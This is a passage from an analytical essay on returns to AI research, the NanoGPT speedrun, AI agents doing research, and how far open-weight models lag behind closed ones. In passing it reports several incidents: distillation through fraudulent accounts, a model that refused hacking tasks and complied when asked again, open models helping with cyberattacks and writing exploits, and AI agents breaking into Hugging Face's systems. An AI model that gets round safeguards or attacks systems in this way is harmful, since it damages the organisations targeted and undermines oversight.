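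If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, λ/β is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Like the exponents in the previous section, it therefore can't show that effort caused the gain, and it depends on what counts as effort. The table calculates this ratio for several of the yearly efficiency gains reported earlier, and for Eth and Davidson's, using two of the earlier growth rates for effort: 2.4-fold a year for staff at AI laboratories and fivefold a year for compute used to train frontier models.

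| Yearly gain in efficiency | λ/β if effort means staff | λ/β if effort means compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (image recognition, 2012–2019) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2.7 times (text prediction, 2012–2023) | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 times (Forethought) | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 16 times (Scher's median for catch-up progress) | 3.2 | 1.7 |

These ratios are illustrations, not estimates, because the staff figure covers only the years since ChatGPT's release and the periods don't match. They show that Eth and Davidson's answer could reverse if computers contributed as much to the progress as researchers did.

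Estimates of returns are also subject to selection bias, because people measure efficiency in fields where it has risen. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms, not just those in AI, in which close to half of the classes had seen essentially no improvement on large problems over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. A return estimated from language models may not hold for whatever method comes next.

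Nine economists, including Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, have since set out a series of models of AI-driven research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In a research note on the paper for METR (2026), two of the nine say they think the most uncertain link is how much a rise in AI's capabilities would speed up algorithmic progress. They call their parameter choices a "very loose" first draft. An acceleration could fade for lack of data, compute or experiments, or because AI systems improved mainly at things other than research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

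### Researchers and their computers

AI research is largely experimental. If every experiment needs scarce chips, hiring more researchers may only lengthen the queue. Economists express this by building effort from two inputs, computing capacity K and researchers L:

E = (a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The constant a weights the two inputs, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). In an invented example, a is 0.5 and a laboratory has ten times as many researchers as before but the same number of chips.

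| σ | Gain in effort from ten times as many researchers | Gain from unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | no limit |

When σ is below 1, the chips set a ceiling. The production function that Douglas and Verstyuk used for the history of AI has σ equal to 1, which rules out a ceiling by assumption.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from how the mix of chips and staff at four leading AI developers changed as the price of computing fell relative to wages. When they counted all research compute alike, σ came out well above 1. But developers have to test some ideas on models nearly as large as their best ones, and those have been growing very quickly. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by how many of these near-frontier experiments it could run,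 σ fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra chips. Data from four companies over one decade can't settle which estimate is right.

Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed stock of chips would slow progress, but they point out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. This helps with tests on a model of constant size, but much less if each new idea has to be tested on the largest model a developer can train, because that model grows as algorithms improve and each test still uses about as much compute.

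*RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten AI systems up to 1,000 chip-hours each to train a language model. The chip-hours a system used had almost no correlation with its progress on benchmarks (−0.01). People preferred the model trained by Gemini 3.8 Flash, which used 19 chip-hours, to models trained by two systems that each used about 1,000. But each system chose how much to use, and a good researcher may need fewer experiments, so we can't infer how any one system would have done with fewer chips.

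### The NanoGPT speedrun

The returns to research are easiest to see where someone has logged both the progress and the work behind it. The closest example in AI is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 1 in 27. Contestants can change almost anything except the stream of training text. Since results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

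Andrej Karpathy's May 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, set the starting time of 45 minutes. The table shows some of the later records.

| Record | Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June 2024 | 31.4 min | tuned settings; a newer way of encoding word order |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 min | the Muon optimizer |
| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 min | components copied from more modern models |
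| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 min | FlexAttention, which lets the model skip distant text cheaply |
| 19 | January 2025 | 3.14 min | 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer |
| 77 | March 2026 | 1.43 min | many small gains since record 19 |
| 82 | April 2026 | about 1.4 min | further small gains |

Muon, the contest's best-known invention, is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its parameters. The standard optimizer, Adam, often makes large adjustments in a few directions and tiny ones in the rest. Muon uses five rounds of matrix multiplication to make the matrix of proposed adjustments about equally strong in every direction. According to Jordan, a model trained with Muon learns as much from a given amount of text as one trained with Adam learns from 1.5 times as much, and Muon adds less than 2% to the running time.

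Progress after January 2025 came in much smaller steps. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025 with rough savings for each. None saved more than four seconds, and together they saved about 28 seconds. About two-thirds of that came from changes to the model and its training, such as starting each training text at the beginning of a document, and the rest came from engineering. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found that most of the contest's speedup came from needing fewer arithmetic operations, whose number fell roughly in line with training time. Using the chips more fully played a relatively minor part.

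The gains per record shrank only once. The first 18 records after the baseline cut the time by an average of 14% each, and the next 63 by an average of 1.3%, with no clear downward trend within those 63. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Nearly all of the first 20 applied or adapted methods already developed elsewhere, and METR counted only one, Muon, as an invention. A third of the later records it classified were inventions. This suggests that the gains shrank because contestants had caught up with published research and had to find new ideas themselves.

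A July study by METR (2026) also estimated the human effort behind the records. Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together improved the training time by 9.8%. METR then had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion, and raised the results by 58% because the model had underestimated the hours for those six. The total was about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. Each 1% improvement cost about $200 up to record 19. After that, each took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, and the cost stayed at that level while the training time more than halved.

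By the equation at the start of this section, the work needed for a 1% improvement rises as A^β. Efficiency doubled while the work needed for each 1% stayed the same, so β was about zero. This fits a simple learning curve poorly. Total effort grew about fivefold between records 19 and 82, and on such a curve the effort needed for each 1% would have grown fivefold too. METR doubts that it would stay constant over a wider range. The contributors said that fewer ideas remained, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to make up for it.

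Pooling the whole contest gives a very different answer. Between the midpoints of the early and later periods, efficiency rose about sixfold and the work needed for a 1% improvement rose more than twelvefold. That would make β about 1.4 and λ/β about 0.7, if λ is 1. But the early improvements took less work because other people had already done the research behind them, so this comparison is weak evidence of how fast ideas get harder to find. It is better evidence of how much work a newcomer saves by borrowing ideas. By METR's estimates, an imported idea took about two hours of work per 1% improvement, and an original one took about eight times as long.

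The estimates of hours worked are the weakest part of the evidence. The total leaves out the time spent by people who tried and never set a record, as well as the roughly 500 hours that one of the two contributors estimated he spent on general thinking and discussion over the year. The AI model's estimates agreed only weakly with the contributors' own. For one record, its estimate was about seven hours, while the contributor remembered 40. If the model's estimates don't capture how difficult the code was to develop, they can't show whether difficulty is increasing either, and METR calls its own finding of stable returns "very weak" for this reason.

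### What carries over to large models

Muon is the strongest evidence that the speedrun matters outside the contest. METR notes that Chinese developers have used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the speedrun's model. Contest methods have also lowered the cost of reproducing the full-sized GPT-2. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of nanochat's recent savings began in the speedrun.

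In October 2024, Jordan tested whether the contest's methods work on larger models by applying them to one with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the usual size. It matched GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. By then the same methods had made the small model train about 3.5 times faster. The two comparisons use different tests, but most but not all of the gain seems to have carried over to the larger model. Jordan concedes that certain tricks are unlikely to work at scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the model.

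A saving that shrinks as models get larger can win a speedrun and still be useless to a frontier developer. The speedrun also misses some of the research that matters most for large models, because an improvement that grows with model size may look worthless on a model that trains in 82 seconds, and no contestant would keep it. The speedrun covers only pre-training.

Experiments also cost less in the contest than in frontier research. Both contributors METR interviewed had spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That is plausible because a full test takes two minutes, so the researchers behind the speedrun's steady returns could test almost any idea they had. METR points out that developers may not know whether a new pre-training method works on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on the training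 run.

### AI systems as researchers

Since late 2025, some of the effort in the speedrun has come from AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. By April 2026, AI systems had each shared credit with a person for four records. *Aster* (2026) gives the improvements for three of them as 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%, about the same as the average improvement from a human record in that period. The largest came from the Aster system, which cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight attempts. Another system, Station, found that the code had been ignoring one of its settings for months, which no person had noticed. METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, but saw little difference between them and a random sample of recent human ideas. More recently, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* claims a time of 77.5 seconds for the company's automated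 system, against a previous best of 79.7.

Successful entries don't show how much failed work preceded them, so METR ran agents itself and tracked their spending. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the researchers on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR started the agents from record 78 because agents in earlier runs from record 12 already knew some of the later solutions.

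With up to $10,000 each, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 improved the time by about 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 1%. People would have improved it by about 4% for the same money. The two models' expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, respectively. Two older models made no real progress. METR's agents had 32 chips and used them wastefully, so experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it was less useful for other models than human contributions were.

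These horizons depend heavily on the price of human work. If a 1% improvement cost people $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon would be only $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. The horizons also went out of date quickly. By October 2026, *TasteVal* (2026) had compared newer models with human experts on other research tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money, counting chips at $2.50 an hour and people at $119 an hour. People never became the better buy within the budgets tested, so the model had no measurable expenditure horizon. However, the experts' results varied widely, and doing well on a set task is easier than improving something dozens of people have spent two years optimising.

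In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the computing company Prime Intellect gave agents more time and hardware. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 spent two weeks on a version of the contest that is scored by the number of training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and a few related settings. They made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 Nvidia H200 chip-hours. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. But when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. They did well at combining and tuning methods that people had recently published, and needed further human records to keep improving. Prime Intellect's staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the work, and sometimes because Opus had stopped to wait for instructions.

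In the equation, these agents add a lot of effort of one kind. If they can find only the easier improvements, their returns will fall faster than people's, as they did in METR's runs, and a second copy of the same agent will mostly find what the first one found, which means λ is low.

*Infrathon* (2026) compared one long agent run with the best of two or four shorter, independent runs that together used the same number of chip-hours. The long run won nine of 12 comparisons, including all six for GPT-6 Astra, but Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on half of its tasks. On the smallest tasks, the best of four short runs did slightly better than the long one. Real research teams share results as they work, so they should lose less from working in parallel than these agents did.

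The large developers mostly measure how much they use AI, which is an input to research. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that Claude writes 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before it introduced its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. METR warns that lines of code are hard to convert into research progress. Staff estimate smaller gains in their own productivity, at around fourfold in a report on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model and twofold in METR's survey. METR advises caution about both estimates.

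AI developers' direct tests of how well agents do AI research are quite small. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that Anthropic has its agents optimise a model on CPUs, while OpenAI gives its agents the NanoGPT speedrun with a single H100 for less than a day. Prime Intellect's own runs covered 18 models and lasted up to eight days on eight H200s. Small tests probably overstate how well agents compare with people, because agents compare best when budgets are low.

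### Who owns the effort

People who enter the speedrun can take their ideas elsewhere, but an agent's work belongs, in practice, to whoever pays for the model and the chips. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison reproduces. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, that is half the researcher's own daily cost.

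The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it automated. This is a commentator's forecast, and headcount is a poor guide to research output. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in workers would make progress only ten times faster, and much less if experiments need chips that the laboratory doesn't have. But even greatly reduced gains would go first to the few companies that can afford such a workforce.

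Small teams can rent agents too, and Prime Intellect, a company well outside the frontier, held the optimizer record in May 2026. However, it had spare chips, and its 14,000 chip-hours were worth about $35,000 at *TasteVal*'s price of $2.50 an hour. One contributor METR interviewed set 18 records for about $3,000, using a free chip on Google's Colab service where he could.

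## How quickly does know-how pass from leading developers to others?

As of 2026, the best open-weight models match the public benchmark scores of the best closed models, whose parameters are private, about four to six months later. On tests with unpublished questions, the lag is closer to eight to ten months. A matching score shows that the follower has reached the same capability, but not how. It may have learned the leader's methods, trained on the leader's outputs or found its own approach, and these have very different costs.

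### Knowing that it works and knowing how

A developer trying to reproduce a rival's advance needs to know that the advance is possible. It also needs the recipe (the method, data and settings) and enough practical skill to make it work on its own machines.

On the day a model comes out, everyone learns that what it does is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the breaking of the four-minute mile, because rivals put more effort into a method once they know it can succeed. Outsiders can sometimes also work out much of how a model was built. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

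Practical skill is harder to observe, but spending on experiments gives some idea of how much each developer has to find out for itself. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) spend much more on computing for experiments than for final training runs. They would have little need to if other companies' recipes worked the first time. The second group of workers at the car plant did well from the start, but they took over a production line that already ran smoothly, an advantage a rival company doesn't have.

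Even a developer that knows exactly how a leading model was made needs time to train its own. Epoch AI assumes that a training run lasts three months, so a follower four months behind the leader would have only one month to find out what the leader had done. Followers have therefore probably begun work well before the leader's release.

### What each channel carries

Papers and published code contain recipes that can save a lot of work, as borrowed ideas did in the NanoGPT speedrun. But leading developers read the same papers and can copy the methods of open models as easily as anyone else.

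Users of an open-weight model get the capability and a base for further training, but they don't learn how the developer made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires. But a good base may be more useful than a recipe. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* gives a second-hand account of how Chinese developers keep up, in which DeepSeek releases a near-frontier base model and the others close the remaining gap through post-training.

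Distillation transfers a capability by training a model on examples of a stronger model's work, which reveal little about how the stronger model was trained. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can bring a developer close to the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so distillation accounts for at most that sixfold reduction.

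Distilled models can also be weaker than their scores suggest. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require broad factual knowledge.

Researchers who change employers take practical skills with them, probably including knowledge of unpublished failed experiments. Some have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, but higher pay draws others to the larger developers. Epoch AI puts early-career research salaries at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are still about twice as high.

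Developers who use ready-made routines from shared tools or a chipmaker's software benefit from the work that made those routines efficient, without having to understand it. But some of this know-how works only with one make of chip. Lin (2026), in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, reports that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend processors and their software. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Lin that 2027 would be critical in determining whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects developers who have already adapted to Chinese chips to have a head start, which suggests that experience with Nvidia's chips transfers only in part.

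Paid access to a running model passes on the least know-how. A customer can use the capability immediately but learns almost nothing about how to produce it, and loses access if the developer withdraws the model. Access is useful to a rival developer mainly because it can train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the simplest formula for a lag:

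gap = D − T

An open-weight model's lag can be measured as the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model had an equal or higher score. In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to gain the remaining nine points.

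Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model released so far and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. Epoch AI had earlier used the same index to find a lag of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

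"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. Requiring a strictly higher score would lengthen the lag from four months to six.

Mozilla got a similar result using METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. It estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months and that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. These figures imply that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones (2^(4.4/5.5)).

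In Mozilla's fit, the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, so open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months if both trends continued. The fit deserves some caution because Mozilla campaigns for openness, and one direct comparison is much less favourable to open models. According to a commenter on *How far behind are open models*, METR measured a horizon of 58 minutes for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 in November 2025, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

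All these figures depend on the choice of test. If developers of open models tune them to well-known benchmarks, the models will match an older closed model's scores before they match its ability, and the lag will look too short. *How far behind are open models*, co-written by the maintainer of the WeirdML benchmark, looks for this effect in 17 public and private benchmarks. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open model passing it, with thresholds usually set at every 5%. The recent lag was 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. On both kinds it was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since.

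CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found an even larger difference for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, which the centre chose before seeing any results, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the public GPQA Diamond benchmark, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 60%.

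Tuning may not account for the whole difference. Some testers protect their questions by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to FrontierMath, a supposedly private benchmark, and that access may have raised closed models' scores. Both problems would make the lag on private tests look too long. But CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it rented itself and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, so bad hosting can't explain CAISI's result. The lag in general ability is probably closer to eight months than four.

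| Estimate | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Mozilla | length of task | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| CAISI | public and private benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |

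Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones on longer hacking tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, it did as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI's estimate of the lag has narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

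AISI warns that this may not last, because two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains in April 2026. Measuring the lag back from an open model can't reveal a new lead until an open model catches up. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate index of hacking ability.

Lags between releases can also understate how far behind followers are in know-how. ChinaTalk's *What it takes to compete in AI* dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, seven months before OpenAI released it. On WeirdML, the first open model to match GPT-4 was Meta's largest Llama 3 model, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Meta released that model in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release but almost two years after OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

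### The spread of reasoning training

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. Developers train such models partly by trial and error, rewarding them for reaching correct answers. On January 20, 2025, just over four months later, DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, which passed several of the same benchmark thresholds as o1-preview. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed reasoning model, in February. By November, Alibaba and Moonshot had both released open reasoning models stronger than R1.

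DeepSeek could move quickly partly because it already had a strong base model, V3, released in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that an updated R1 from May 2025 took 4.0 × 10^24 in total, about a fifth more. The updated R1 scored 142 on Epoch's index, up from 133 for V3. That 9-point gain is slightly larger than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

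Epoch guesses that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1, but calls this estimate speculative. It also thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated. Excluding staff and experiments, R1's training would have cost about $5.4 million on the hypothetical chip used earlier to convert compute into dollars.

Copying R1's reasoning into an existing model was far cheaper. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers, and Epoch AI estimates that such a copy needs around 4 billion tokens of data. By the 6 × N × D rule, training a 14-billion-parameter model on those tokens once takes about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which would cost about $450 on the same hypothetical chip. Buying that many tokens of answers would cost about $14,000 at DeepSeek's 2026 price for V4 Pro. But Alibaba had already used about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train the base model, nearly 5,000 times as much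 as the copying took. That training would cost about $2.2 million.

The copies differ greatly in how much of R1's ability they kept. The table gives their scores on three benchmarks.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy in Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Copy in Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
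| Copy in Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Copy in Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those a model uses for each token. The smallest copy's score was 86% of R1's on MATH, the easiest of the three tests, but only 36% of R1's on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, after adjusting for random guessing, R1 scored 62% and the smallest copy 12%. A comparison based only on MATH would therefore suggest that a very small model had nearly caught up with R1.

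Training a model on R1's answers, a form of distillation, did not give anyone DeepSeek's ability to produce them. Epoch AI cites researcher Nathan Lambert's point that reasoning well across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale trial-and-error training. A developer that relies on distillation will probably still have to build practice environments and run that training itself.

R1 did not fully catch up with the frontier on WeirdML. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also claims that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", unlike GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two open models from 2026. "No one" is surely an exaggeration, but the claim suggests that R1's benchmark scores reached the frontier's level well before its practical usefulness did.

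### What slows the spread

Leading developers now reveal much less about their work. ChinaTalk was already describing frontier research as "closed-door" soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. Epoch AI's dataset includes training-compute estimates for the open models DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, but not for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2. Some developers also withhold their best models or offer them only to selected customers, so rivals cannot distil them.

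Distillation became an open dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. In the autumn Anthropic reported more such attempts, and OpenAI said it had stopped an effort, partly by people associated with Moonshot, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Moonshot had already denied that the gains in Kimi K3 came from distillation, attributing them to changes in the model's architecture.

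Technical safeguards against distillation may already be slowing some developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, partly because these safeguards had improved. That explanation comes from one unnamed person. In the same week Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, so the safeguards had not stopped its progress altogether.

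The US government has done less to regulate distillation than chips. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist for it.

Since November 19, however, some overseas data centres have needed a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its export rules. The rule restricts compute rather than know-how, but a follower needs compute to use what it has learned. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months,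 if it loses all its overseas computing power. Chan told Lin that blocking distillation would affect updates to existing models sooner, while the chip rule would have more effect on the large training runs behind new flagship models.

The supply of open weights also depends on companies' release policies, which can change. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in July 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but in April 2026 the company released its Muse Spark model without the weights. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example. If a few leading open developers closed their models, the measured lag could grow quickly even though nobody had lost any know-how.

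### Arguments over restriction

The argument for withholding weights is strongest for hacking and other dangerous abilities. AISI points out that a developer can't monitor, correct or withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, and that users can remove its safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but complied when asked again a few times. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per attack, before users received the update. If open models lagged further behind, defenders would have more time to prepare with the best closed models.

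Open weights help defenders too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

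AISI also lists benefits of open models that are unrelated to hacking. An organisation can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research requires access to the weights. Open models are also cheaper to run. On tasks that both always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

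The argument for restricting distillation is mainly that developers have less reason to pay for research if rivals can cheaply copy the results. Epoch AI says research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable. But Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that frontier developers routinely use on their own models, so its objection is to rivals doing it without permission. Defences against distillation also affect honest customers. Zhou describes one, used by Anthropic, that stops users from editing the history of a conversation.

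Chan expects the chip rule to widen the gap between Chinese and American models in the near term. But he thinks the rule could also make Chinese developers less vulnerable to such controls later, as they move to domestic chips.

These measures can delay rivals, but none can hide that a capability is possible. The delay may justify the drawbacks when a particular model could do serious harm and defenders will use the extra months. The case for delay is much weaker for know-how that mostly makes ordinary capabilities cheaper.

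## Does spreading know-how to more developers make costs fall faster?

Sharing know-how probably makes AI cheaper faster, but nobody has measured by how much. In chipmaking and wartime shipbuilding, companies learned a great deal from one another, though a chipmaker learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. Shared learning isn't in itself a reason to divide the work among more developers, because one developer doing all of it would learn as much as ten who told each other everything.

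### Private and shared learning

In "The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing" (1962), Kenneth Arrow assumed that a whole economy accumulates experience through investment. In his model, new machines are better because of all earlier investment, whoever made it. Everyone's costs fall, but companies invest too little because others get much of the benefit without paying.

Michael Spence's "The Learning Curve and Competition" (1981) is about companies that learn from their own output. The largest producer gets the lowest costs, which helps it win more customers and learn more. The Boston Consulting Group used this logic to advise clients to pursue volume and market share early, before rivals could move down the learning curve.

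Most industries fall somewhere in between. A simple way to describe them is to give each team an effective experience of

E = x + θ · (X − x)

where x is the team's own experience and X is everyone's combined. θ is the value of a rival's experience relative to the team's own. It is 0 if all know-how stays private and 1 if teams learn as much from each other's work as from their own.

Suppose ten equal teams each have one unit of experience, and the learning rate is 20%.

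| θ | Effective experience of each team | Cost, compared with working in isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1/3 | 4 | 64% |
| 1 | 10 | 48% |

A single developer with all ten units would also reach 48%. If θ is 1/3 and the ten units are split among ten teams, each team's costs are 34% higher than the single developer's. It would take 28 teams of that size to match the single developer's costs.

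Spreading the work across more developers makes costs fall faster only if it changes the work being done. It may attract people who would not otherwise have contributed, or lead teams to try a wider range of ideas. Sharing can also stop teams from repeating each other's failures, though a single developer might avoid this repetition too if it coordinated its staff well.

θ also determines how much a leader gains from its size. Imagine one company with half of all experience and ten rivals with 5% each. If know-how stays private, the leader's costs are 48% of a rival's. If θ is 1/3, they are 82%, and if θ is 1 there is no difference.

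The formula ignores delay, which matters a lot in a fast-growing field. If experience grows fivefold a year, as the compute for frontier models has, the total from six months ago is 45% of today's. Sharing all know-how after six months is then about as useful as sharing 45% of it immediately. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to eight months in test scores. If know-how lagged by the same amount, θ would be between about 0.34 and 0.58 at the same growth rate, but the lag in know-how may be different.

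### Spillovers in chipmaking and shipbuilding

The most detailed estimates of θ come from memory chips. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) covers 32 companies and seven generations of DRAM chips between 1974 and 1992. Early in a chip's life, chipmakers might have to throw away 90% of what they made, but with experience they could get that below 10%.

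Irwin and Klenow had quarterly figures for each company's shipments and for the average price, but not for costs. They inferred costs from market shares, using a standard model of competition in which bigger sellers have lower costs:

cost = price · (1 − s/1.8)

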